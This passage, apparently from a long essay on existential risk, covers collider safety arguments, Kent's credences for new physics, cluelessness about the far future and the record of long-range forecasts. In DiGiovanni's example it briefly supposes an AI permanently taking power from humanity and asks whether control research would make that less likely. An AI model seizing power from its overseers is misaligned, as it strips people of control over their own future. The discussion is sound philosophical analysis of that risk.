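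Ellis and colleagues give several arguments that microscopic black holes are not dangerous. Physicists expect such holes to evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, though no experiment has detected that radiation directly. If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have left billions of them inside the Earth and the Sun with no visible effect. This argument does not cover stable black holes without a charge. But a black hole would lose its charge by a process much like the one that makes it evaporate, so if physicists are wrong about evaporation, it would probably keep its charge. If some unknown process removed the charge anyway, such black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed the white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers observe.

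In discussing the research behind this analysis, Ord and colleagues agree that several arguments together are much stronger than one alone. If three arguments each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. Arguments that share physical assumptions are usually more likely to fail together, but here the link between evaporation and charge strengthens the case for safety.

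Ellis and colleagues conclude that the LHC poses no conceivable danger but give no probability. Four of the five worked in CERN's theory division. Kent wanted such reviews to involve experts with no stake in the experiment, and Ord and colleagues recommend having a second team argue that the danger is real.

### Where the missing probability could come from

Ord and colleagues call P(*X*|not *A*) the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and it can decide the result. In their LHC example, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people, which allows a risk of about 1.5 × 10^-7. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the collider's risk is acceptable if P(*X*|not *A*) is 1 in 10,000 (650 expected deaths) but too high if it is 1 in 1,000 (6,500). We can't work out which figure is right from past flawed safety arguments, because none was followed by the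 end of the world. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but it would almost certainly have done so even if the risk had been one in a million.

The best available basis for estimating P(*X*|not *A*) is what we would believe about the danger without the failed argument. Jaffe and colleagues observe that the assumptions that defeat the cosmic-ray bounds would not make dangerous strangelets more likely. Even without the evidence from the Moon, a catastrophe would still require all four conditions to hold. If each had an independent probability of 1 in 100, the chance of catastrophe would be 10^-8, and a possible flaw in the cosmic-ray argument would add almost nothing to a reported risk of one in a billion. In the worked example, the second term exceeds the first only if P(*X*|not *A*) is above about one in a million.

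That estimate has its own weaknesses. The figures of 1 in 100 are invented, and all four conditions depend on one theory of how quarks behave, so a single error could make several of them more likely at once. If the theory is wrong, there might also be a danger that nobody has listed. Ord and colleagues are right that a report's one in a billion should not be taken at face value, but their formula alone does not justify raising it a hundredfold. The formula shows which further argument is needed, and physicists have at least part of that argument for strangelets.

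For the same reason, the method would not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues argue that no known mechanism connects a falling pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. Colliders differ because physicists can describe a mechanism for disaster, even if they think it almost certainly does not work.

### Kent's credences for new physics

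Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, turns from a feared consequence of unknown physics to a hoped-for one. He thinks quantum theory may be incomplete, for three reasons. The standard version does not say precisely what counts as a measurement. Nobody has evidence that gravity obeys quantum rules. Current physics also seems to leave consciousness with no effect on what bodies do, which makes it puzzling that pleasure and pain fit the needs of survival so well.

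Kent's proposals include path-guided laws, under which the probability of a sequence of events depends partly on the shape of the whole sequence. He illustrates the idea with ten balls divided equally between two urns. If someone repeatedly picks a ball at random and moves it to the other urn, the number in the first urn hovers around five. Kent then adds a rule that favours histories in which the number falls steadily to zero over twenty moves. The number now typically drifts downwards, and an observer who saw that drift could infer the rule. Kent wants cosmologists to look for similar patterns in the history of the universe, and sees the hints that dark energy varies as a further reason to look.

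He publishes his credences in a table, given here with the effects he expects.

| Hypothesis | Credence | Effect if true |
|---|---|---|
| Path-guided laws | 0.25 | New understanding of quantum theory and cosmology |
| Gravity is not quantum | 0.25 | New understanding of fundamental physics |
| Post-quantum measurements, which reveal more than quantum theory allows | 0.1 | New understanding of quantum theory |
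| These give much more powerful computing in theory | 0.04 | Possible technological revolution |
| They do so in the medium term | 0.01 | Revolution in technology and AI |
| New laws connected with consciousness | 0.2 | New understanding of mind and matter |
| These allow a working consciousness meter | 0.15 | Revolution in policy and ethics |
| They give much more powerful computing in theory | 0.12 | Possible revolution in technology and AI |
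| They do so in the medium term | 0.01 | Revolution in technology and AI |

Ord and colleagues' formula can break down Kent's credence of 0.01 in computing from post-quantum measurements. Let *A* now be the claim that standard quantum measurement theory is correct, and *X* the arrival of much more powerful computing from its failure. If *A* is true, *X* cannot happen. Kent gives 0.1 to *A* being false, so if his figures are credences in each whole hypothesis, they imply a 10 per cent chance of *X* when *A* is false. The safety reports lacked a probability of this kind, and Kent supplies it by judgement.

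### From new physics to research priorities

Kent's practical argument starts from the possibility that AI will surpass people at physics within a few decades, leaving humans about 30 years to steer the subject. He argues that a discovery in that period can affect our longer-term welfare only if it affects the development of AI. New elementary particles probably would not do that, and he sees no good reason to expect a new source of energy, but a new kind of computing might affect AI. Under some altered versions of quantum theory, if engineers could control the effects perfectly, solving certain very hard problems would be almost as easy as checking a proposed answer. Kent doubts that anyone could achieve such control, but thinks a smaller gain is possible.

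If such a discovery is coming, he would rather people make it while they can still build human values and safeguards into AI systems than leave it to machines that design themselves. He concludes that even a small probability *p*, multiplied by so large an impact *I*, justifies research programmes, and would even if his credences were a thousand times smaller.

He says the steps need much more scrutiny and calls the essay a manifesto for a research programme. In his view, the preference for human discovery holds only to the extent that people can steer AI well, and expert opinion on that "ranges from hubris to despair". He also warns that a large number of improbable claims with enormous stakes can overwhelm rational decision-making, a problem known as Pascal's mugging and closely related to fanaticism. Before relying on *pI*, he wants a minimum for *p*, a maximum for *I*, and a survey of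 other hypotheses with similar products.

Even with those limits, *pI* measures the importance of the discovery, while the value of research depends on how much difference the research makes. Suppose a programme raises the chance of making the discovery in time from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent, and an early human discovery makes a good long-term outcome one percentage point more likely. The programme then raises the probability of that outcome by one in a million. If 10^14 future lives are at stake, the expected gain is 100 million lives, and credences a thousand times smaller would still leave 100,000. But the early discovery might instead speed up AI before anyone had learned to control it. If it made a good outcome one point *less* likely, the programme would lose 100 million lives in expectation. None of the credences in Kent's table settles whether the effect would be good or bad, and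 the table's last column describes impacts in words, so nobody can calculate *pI* from it.

### What stated credences can do

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, rightly argues that we cannot avoid using rough and contested expert probabilities when a decision cannot wait. Kent's table is more useful than a remark that new physics "might" transform computing, because a physicist who finds 0.1 absurd can change it and see how much of the conclusion still holds. The table also treats the failure of a theory separately from the technology that might follow. Kent supports his high figures partly by noting that scientists have usually been overconfident in their current theories. That history is a reason to expect that quantum theory will be replaced one day, but a much weaker reason to expect that the replacement will make computers more powerful.

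Putting a number on a judgement adds no evidence for it, though readers may take the number for a measurement. Kent's 2003 paper describes an example from before the first atomic bomb test, when physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no such figure in the original analysis, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

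Kent has bet the physicist Renato Renner that physics will go beyond standard quantum measurement theory by 2040, staking one case of wine against Renner's 100. At those odds, Kent should accept if he thinks the probability is above about 1 per cent, and Renner should accept if he thinks it is below that. The bet is therefore compatible with the 0.1 in the table but falls far short of confirming it. Even if Kent wins, that will not settle whether the new physics can be used to build a better computer.

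## Whether preventing extinction is good, and possibilities nobody has thought of

Human survival might do good or harm, as might the discovery of Kent's new physics. The fund described earlier assumed that future lives will on the whole be worth living when it chose its safety programme over vaccines. If the future contains more suffering than happiness, preventing extinction makes the world worse, and a larger population makes the damage greater.

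### Why the future might be good, and why it might not

The best reason for optimism is that people want good lives. Nearly everyone tries to avoid pain and provide for their family, better technology helps them succeed, and few people want suffering for its own sake. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that is sceptical about predicting the far future, lists trends consistent with this: people live longer, more of them have clean water and enough food, and fewer children die of infections. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people have also extended their moral concern from their own tribe to all of humanity.

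But beings without power may gain little from what people want for themselves. Farmers keep billions of animals, and rising incomes increase the demand for meat. Suppose one human life is worth 1, and the ten animals raised to feed that person each have a life worth –0.2. The total is –1, and doubling the person's happiness would only raise it to zero. According to *Axiological Cluelessness*, most specialists think that wild animals probably experience more suffering than enjoyment, and natural selection may favour unpleasant feelings because they help animals survive. If computers can ever have experiences, their owners might create suffering minds as cheaply as happy ones. Some philosophers also worry about s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), because a few such futures could outweigh many pleasant ones.

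The argument from motives supports thinking that future people will more likely than not be glad to be alive. It is much less useful for estimating total welfare if most future minds are animals or machines.

When the fund considered only the size of the future, its safety programme was worth about 10,100 lives. If the fund now has a 60 per cent credence that the future will be good and a 40 per cent credence that it will be equally bad, the programme is worth about 2,000. If its credence in a good future falls to about 55 per cent, the programme does only as well as the vaccines. If bad futures would be twice as bad as good ones would be good, the fund needs a credence of about 70 per cent for the programme to match the vaccines.

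The larger the future, the more the programme's value depends on small differences in the credence that the future will be good. With Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives, the programme is worth 20 trillion lives if that credence is 51 per cent, and does 20 trillion lives' worth of harm if it is 49 per cent. Nobody can judge the distant future accurately enough to tell those two credences apart.

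### Complete and partial ignorance

*Axiological Cluelessness* distinguishes two degrees of ignorance about the future's net value. In the strong form, we know nothing about it, so every good future is as probable as an equally bad one, and the expected value of the long-term future is zero. In the weak form, we know something, but so little that we should allow for our ignorance when we calculate expected value.

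The preprint applies both forms to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion on health systems to prevent biological catastrophes. The cost of saving one year of life is

*C*/(*NLR*),

where *C* is the $250 billion, *N* is the expected number of such catastrophes in a century without the spending, *L* is the number of life-years each would destroy, and *R* is the fraction of the risk that the spending removes, which they put at 1 per cent. The charities that GiveWell recommends save a year of life for about $100. With *L* at 10^16, the health spending matches them if *N* is at least 1 in 40,000.

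Under the strong form, *L* includes only people alive now. Eight billion people with 50 years left each have 4 × 10^11 life-years in total, so the cost of saving a year rises by a factor of 25,000. The preprint reports that the health spending is then less cost-effective than the charities on five of its six estimates. By the preprint's formula, it should probably be less cost-effective on all six, because it now matches the charities only if *N* is above 0.6, nearly four times Ord's estimate of existential risk from all causes combined.

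For the weak form, the preprint spreads credence over 100 futures, from one in which every life is good to one in which every life is bad, and then shifts some of it towards the good half. It reports that the health spending beats the charities on most estimates once the good half has 50.1 per cent of the credence, and concludes that the case for reducing extinction risk is quite robust. The formula again gives a less favourable result, because 50.1 per cent is enough only if *N* is at least 1 in 40. The threshold rises to 52.5 per cent if *N* is 1 in 1,000, and to 75 per cent if *N* is 1 in 10,000. Someone who thinks a biological catastrophe is unlikely to end humanity this century therefore needs real confidence that the future will be good to favour the health spending.

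The case for the strong form rests partly on Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history. New knowledge, including moral and political ideas, shapes history, and nobody can predict what people will learn, because anyone who could would already know it. Popper's argument makes it hard to believe that we can foresee particular discoveries, but we may still foresee some of the purposes people will use them for. Even if we could predict nothing, it would not follow that good and bad futures are equally probable.

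### When unknown effects cancel

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a cathedral musician who said that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we can rarely foresee the most important consequences of what we do. If he is right, anyone who wants to choose the act with the best consequences is clueless, meaning that they have no adequate grounds for saying which of two acts has better consequences overall.

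In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) explains why even trivial acts can have enormous effects. Stopping to help an old woman across the road delays her, the helper and the people they meet by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who does different things and has different descendants, so the effects do not fade over time.

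Unforeseen effects are also unlikely to balance out. Suppose each one is a coin toss that adds or removes one unit of value. After 10,000 tosses the total is on average about 80 units from zero, and after a million it is about 800. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will turn out better than another.

She still thinks that we can choose between acts, because unforeseen effects of this kind cancel out in *expected* value. Helping the old woman might lead to a tyrant's birth, and so might walking on. We have no more reason to expect one than the other, so we give both the same credence, and together they add nothing to the comparison. The choice then depends only on the benefit to the old woman.

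This reasoning uses the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and its results do depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as in Bertrand's paradox. Good futures get 50 per cent if we divide futures into good and bad, but 25 per cent if we divide them into good, bad for people, bad for animals and bad for digital minds. Greaves thinks the principle is much less troublesome in cases like the old woman's, where each possibility has an exact mirror image.

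She accepts that it does not apply when we have evidence on both sides and cannot weigh it. Mogensen describes her example of bednets against malaria. There is some reason to think that saving children's lives will make the future population larger, and some reason to think it will make it smaller. There are also reasons to think a larger population would be good and reasons to think it would be bad. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.)

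New evidence affects the two kinds of ignorance differently. If a walker knows nothing about which of two roads leads to the village, faint cart tracks on one of them are enough to decide. But if a farmer points left, a postman points right, and the walker can't tell who knows the area better, the tracks may not help much.

Our ignorance about the future's net value looks more like the walker's trouble with the farmer and the postman. Human motives and factory farming are both evidence about that value, but nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. *Axiological Cluelessness* pairs every utopia with an equally plausible dystopia, but the two are equally plausible only if we ignore that most people would rather build the utopia. An expected value of exactly zero is therefore no better supported than one slightly above or below it.

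### Credences without a single value

One response to conflicting evidence is to use imprecise credences, which are sets or ranges of probabilities, instead of single numbers. The fund might use the range from 40 to 70 per cent for the probability that the future will be good. At 40 per cent, the safety programme does as much harm as losing about 2,000 lives, and at 70 per cent it does as much good as saving about 4,000.

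Mogensen combines imprecise credences with the maximality rule, under which one option is better than another only if it has higher expected value on every probability in the set. The programme is worth less than the 1,000 lives saved by the vaccines at 40 per cent but more at 70 per cent, so neither option is better. They are not equally good either, since neither would be better even if the vaccines saved another 500 lives.

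The vaccines also have long-term effects. If the campaign raised or lowered the probability of extinction by one in ten billion, it would change the expected number of future lives by about 1,000, as many as it saves directly. Mogensen uses this kind of uncertainty to question a choice most people find easy. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500, whereas the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a special experience. He argues that someone who cares only about the total good, and who accepts imprecise credences and maximality, need not prefer the malaria charity.

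Mogensen regards this as a challenge that someone may yet meet. He concludes that we lack a convincing decision theory that can give the long run serious weight, account for our uncertainty, and still support the usual rankings of charities.

The fund's range is open to challenge. The safety programme would have been the better choice throughout a range of 56 to 70 per cent, and it is hard to say why 40 is a better lower limit than 56. The fund cannot solve this by choosing the widest possible range. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that this can make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose you start with every credence between 0 and 1 that an urn contains only green marbles. After you draw a hundred green marbles in a row, each of those credences has risen, but the ones that started close enough to zero are still close to zero, so your range is as wide as before.

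Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, suggests that our credences in such cases are fragile, meaning that further evidence or thought could easily change them. The fund could then keep a single best guess of 55 per cent and treat its fragility as a reason for research. Suppose a study would change the guess to either 80 or 30 per cent, with equal probability. The fund would choose the safety programme at 80 per cent, gaining about 6,100 lives, and the vaccines at 30 per cent. On average it would save about 3,500 lives, compared with 1,000 if it chose now. But the study would have to be reliable, and it is hard to imagine one that could change anyone's estimate of the value of the next million years by that much.

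### Outcomes nobody has described

So far the fund has known what it was uncertain about, whereas the family with the well, in the earlier example, did not know about the slurry pit up the hill. DiGiovanni thinks anyone who tries to do the most good for everyone, however distant, is in a position like the family's. Some of the consequences that determine whether an act is good overall may never have occurred to anyone. Others come under descriptions as broad as "humans settle space", which covers both wonderful and terrible histories.

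DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one act for its total consequences, we need grounds for expecting that a fully informed version of ourselves would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such grounds.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences is that coarse for every pair of acts.

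If he is right, nobody is ever justified in preferring one act to another because of its total consequences for the world. But he thinks people can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion.

Greaves and MacAskill treat unawareness like ordinary uncertainty because missing a detail of an outcome and missing a fact both leave us with an expected value that more information might change. DiGiovanni objects that we can describe and compare the possible outcomes under ordinary uncertainty, but not under unawareness. A card player who doesn't know the next card can still work out what each card would be worth, unless they also don't know the rules.

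The fund must give its catch-all for missing possibilities a value as well as a credence. If the credence is 5 per cent, the fund must still judge how the two options compare if one of those possibilities is true. On the possibilities it has listed, and assuming a good future, the safety programme leads the vaccines by about 9,100 lives. The vaccines come out ahead overall if they lead by more than about 173,000 lives on average across the missing possibilities. A change of less than two in a hundred million in the probability of extinction would be enough to produce that lead. DiGiovanni objects that any value the fund enters for the catch-all would be arbitrary.

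DiGiovanni is right that not knowing which option the missing possibilities favour does not make their balance exactly zero. He argues that the possibilities on our list are a biased sample. A person who likes to act may think of more reasons for acting, a cautious person may think of more dangers, and what they happen to read influences them both. Discovering an unwelcome possibility should also change what we expect of the others we have missed. But his argument does not show how wide a range the fund should use, and the limits of a wide range may be as arbitrary as a single number.

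His main example is research on controlling AI systems so that they cannot take power from humanity. Such research might succeed, but it might also speed up AI development, make companies complacent or draw people away from more useful work. To illustrate, he supposes that it could change the probability of a permanent AI takeover by anything from a decrease of 2 percentage points to an increase of 1. He says that he made these numbers up, and that nobody has grounds for a narrower range. He also doubts that we can tell whether space settlement by humans would be better than settlement by AI, so even a successful project might not improve the world.

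Greaves and MacAskill believe that longtermism can hold even when credences are imprecise. They think no reasonable set of credences includes one on which spending $100 to reduce the risk from AI saves only 0.001 lives. DiGiovanni thinks this underestimates how easily such work could backfire. The two sides disagree about the lower end of the range, and neither has much evidence about it.

### Discoveries that reverse a verdict

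Bostrom calls a consideration crucial if taking it into account would overturn our conclusion about what to do. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a system for deflecting asteroids.

1. A large asteroid could kill everyone, so the government should build the system.
2. The same system could steer an asteroid towards the Earth, and someone may be more likely to do that than a large asteroid is to hit us naturally. The government should not build it.
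3. Progress in spaceflight will soon give several countries this ability anyway, and a shared system under joint inspection is safer than secret rival ones. The government should build it.
4. A civilisation that survives may spread factory farming across thousands of planets. The government should not build it.

Each step is at least arguable, and someone who stopped at the first, second or third would reach a different answer from someone who took one more step. DiGiovanni argues that people trying to improve the far future have found so many such reversals that they should expect to find more.

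How much undiscovered considerations could change our verdict depends on their size relative to the ones we know. If each new consideration matters half as much as the one before, the first determines the verdict, because all the later ones together (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) can't outweigh it. If each outweighs all the earlier ones combined, the present verdict is very weak evidence of the final one. Whether the whole future is good or bad is an especially important question here, because the answer can reverse everything we had concluded about survival.

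### What can still guide a choice

Known considerations can still matter when unknown ones are larger. Suppose an act has a known benefit of 100 units, while its unknown effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000. The act has only a 54 per cent chance of turning out well, but its expected value is still 100. DiGiovanni would deny that the curve is centred exactly on zero. The reply therefore works better for someone who accepts Greaves's reasoning about the old woman than for someone who thinks the unknown effects are like those of the bednets.

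DiGiovanni lists Ngo's objection that we are also unaware of many possibilities in everyday decisions, where we are presumably not clueless. DiGiovanni answers that in ordinary life we usually understand the causes at work and have a record of success, but he thinks we have neither when we try to improve the world as a whole. In his view, our understanding is too coarse when arbitrary choices about missing details could change the answer.

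DiGiovanni reports that Chappell and Mogensen reply that some acts obviously have better consequences than others, so an argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. He answers that the total consequences of an act are far too complicated for us to simply see. He seems to be right about the total, but we can see that a bednet protects a child from malaria, and that remains a good reason to provide one.

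Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that a competition for replies to DiGiovanni's argument attracted 76 essays. Several of the best essays proposed different rules for choosing with imprecise credences. The judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, said that none of the essays had significantly changed their minds, and withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. This is weak evidence that the replies fail, since DiGiovanni wrote the argument and the other two judges are philosophers sympathetic to it.

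Another reply is that extinction is permanent, whereas survivors can learn more about what makes a future good and change course. Suppose the fund gives good futures and equally bad ones the same probability, but expects later generations to recognise one in five of the bad ones in time to make them neutral. The safety programme is then worth about 1,000 lives, as many as the vaccines save.

But the people in charge may not want to change course. The rulers of a permanent dictatorship would not want to end it, and people who profited from suffering might never look for an alternative. One in five could therefore be far too optimistic for the worst futures, which affect the calculation most. Saving money for later generations has the same problem, because they may spend it badly.

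Greaves and MacAskill have a reply that does not require survival to be good. If some civilisation will last for a very long time whatever we do, perhaps under the control of AI, we can try to make it better, which would be worthwhile even if its total value stayed below zero. *Axiological Cluelessness* similarly concludes that, under the strong form of cluelessness, reducing s-risks could still have enormous value although preventing extinction would not. But such work may also affect the probability of extinction. On the fund's figures, an accidental change of one in a billion in that probability would gain or lose about 10,100 lives if the future is good, and the gains and losses would be swapped if it is bad.

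## The record of long-range forecasts and the cost of settling on one picture

DiGiovanni thinks people who try to improve the far future lack the record of success that supports everyday choices. The record of forecasts over a few years or decades shows that some people can forecast some things, but it gives little help in choosing between pictures of the next million years.

### What the older studies found

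In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected thousands of probabilities that experts had given for political and economic events, mostly up to five years ahead. People often cite the book for the claim that accuracy declines towards chance after about five years. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) re-examined the scores and found a smaller decline than the claim had led him to expect. Only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by 2005, so the book could not show how accurate experts are over those periods.

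Muehlhauser also looked for older long-range forecasts to score, and concluded that very little can be learned from them. One forecast in 1964 was for "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and hardly any studies compared their accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as extending the current trend. Without that comparison, a forecaster can get an excellent record by predicting only the obvious.

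### Bombs and borders over 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored some longer-range forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare and test a nuclear weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away.

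The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly but do sometimes change. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12 per cent of the nuclear questions and 23 per cent of the border questions.

They measured error with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. One who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

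| Subject and years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always predicting no change | Always giving the true average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

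The last column is a demanding test, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the true rates. The nuclear specialists clearly beat it at 10 and 25 years. On the 25-year questions, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent for countries that did go nuclear and 9 per cent for those that did not, compared with 52 and 13 per cent from the other forecasters. Specialists on borders did no better than other forecasters, possibly because the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the causes of secession.

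This is real evidence of skill at forecasting 25 years ahead, but there isn't much of it. The nuclear result depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10 per cent, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

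They also fitted a curve to the errors and extended it. Just after 50 years, the border forecasts on that curve become no better than saying 50 per cent every time, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts are still better than that after a century. But 50 per cent is a poor standard for rare events. Somebody who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and predicted no change everywhere would have had an error of 0.12 over 25 years, about half the error from saying 50 per cent.

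The 1997 group also gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists put this at 11 per cent within 25 years and 40 per cent within 100, and the others at 18 and 42 per cent. Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Even if the true risk had been 5 per cent a year, there would have been a 28 per cent chance of 25 years without nuclear use, so a good score is weak evidence of good judgement. The problem is worse for extinction, because nobody would be left to give a bad score to forecasters who had thought it unlikely.

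### A tournament on extinction

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that can stand in for distant ones. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was an attempt to learn something despite these problems. Its 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

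According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. In Thorstad's model with two dangerous centuries, a 1 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth nearly six times as much if we use the experts' estimate instead of the superforecasters'.

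Participants had four months to discuss their reasons and could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, which fits that explanation but would also fit a sincere belief that the danger is decades away.

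The failure to agree may also be partly due to the format. In the online discussion of the announcement, one participant doubted that written comments at long intervals could settle such complicated questions, and another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback. One reader noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Four months of hasty notes between strangers is a poor test of whether better arguments could narrow the gap.

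By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend.

Experts and superforecasters also made large mistakes over only three years. Experts had given AI systems an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given them 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but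 it cost $7.50.

The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but so far the correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks have all been close to zero. The experts were less wrong about AI, but this is weak grounds for favouring their long-run estimates, because they were more wrong about hydrogen and because knowing how fast AI will improve is different from knowing whether it will kill everyone. More questions will be resolved in 2030, and they may reveal a relationship that the first 38 were too few to show.

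### From decades to millennia

Tarsney's far future begins a thousand years from now, which is 40 times as far ahead as the longest forecasts Tetlock has scored and more than 300 times as far as the tournament's. A million years is 40,000 times as far ahead as the nuclear specialists forecast. No one has a comparable record at those distances, and the 2030 results will not provide one.

The gap matters most for claims about what people will do, such as whether they will settle other stars or keep the risk of destroying themselves low. A short record is an especially poor test of claims about that risk. Suppose one model implies a constant 1 per cent chance of destruction every year and another implies 0.1 per cent. A civilisation has a 78 per cent chance of surviving 25 years under the first model and a 98 per cent chance under the second, so a 25-year record of survival is little evidence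 for either. But the models differ greatly over a thousand years, with a chance of survival of about 1 in 23,000 under the first and 37 per cent under the second.

### Who draws the picture

When forecasts cannot be checked, researchers' shared assumptions have more influence on which futures they take seriously. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at existential-risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, criticised their own field for this in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They call the field's most influential framework the "techno-utopian approach" and say it rests on transhumanism (support for using technology to go beyond present human biology), total utilitarianism (ranking outcomes by their total welfare) and strong longtermism.

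These commitments affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's 2013 paper counts futures in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity as existential catastrophes. That would include a small, peaceful society that lasts a million years, even though some people might hope for such a future. Cremer and Kemp object that most people do not share the vision of expansion behind such definitions. They also warn that this vision can make dangerous measures look proportionate, since almost anything seems justified if the alternative is to lose 10^45 lives.

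In an online post published with the paper, Cremer described pressure to stay within the framework. Senior researchers had told them privately that criticising prominent figures might cost them funding, and some had tried to stop publication. If most of a field's money comes from a few donors with similar views, young researchers have good reason to choose questions that interest those donors. People with other views may never apply, and alternatives can then disappear without anyone having refuted them. Cremer wanted large funding bodies to be broken up and institutes to rely less on any one source.

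According to the same post, some early readers replied that no such approach existed, or that it was not dominant, and that the field was already diverse and welcomed criticism. A reader of the tournament's announcement quoted its finding that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and its donors pay for much of the research on existential risk. The finding supports the claim that the field draws on a small circle, but it doesn't show that the circle causes the high estimates, because people who already think extinction is likely have more reason to join.

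The evidence on funding is also mixed. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest of these donors, employed Muehlhauser when he reported that little could be learned from past forecasts, and it helped pay for the 25-year study. At least one major funder was therefore willing to support work that could cast doubt on its own reasoning.

Another reply is that much of the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on the grand vision, because humanity could have a vast future on Earth alone and extinction would also kill everyone now alive. Cremer and Kemp could easily accept the second point. They want to study how extinction might happen separately from why it would be bad, and they think the present framework mixes the two questions.

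They also want the public to have more say. A citizens' assembly could reasonably decide how much danger people should accept for the sake of a larger future, but it couldn't settle whether dark energy is constant. Present voters also might not speak for future people, whose lives make up most of what is at stake.

The origin of a picture of the future affects how much weight to give to agreement about it, though it does not show whether the picture is true. If an institute hires fifty people partly because they find space settlement plausible, learning that all fifty find it plausible adds very little evidence that it is.

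### What reliance on one model costs

A single model usually produces a single range of answers, which can be mistaken for a measure of all the uncertainty. The tournament's median estimates of extinction risk had 95 per cent confidence intervals whose upper ends were only two to five times the lower ends. One reader explained that these intervals show how precisely the survey located the group's median, not how uncertain each forecaster was. Another had taken them to mean that forecasters were surprisingly sure.

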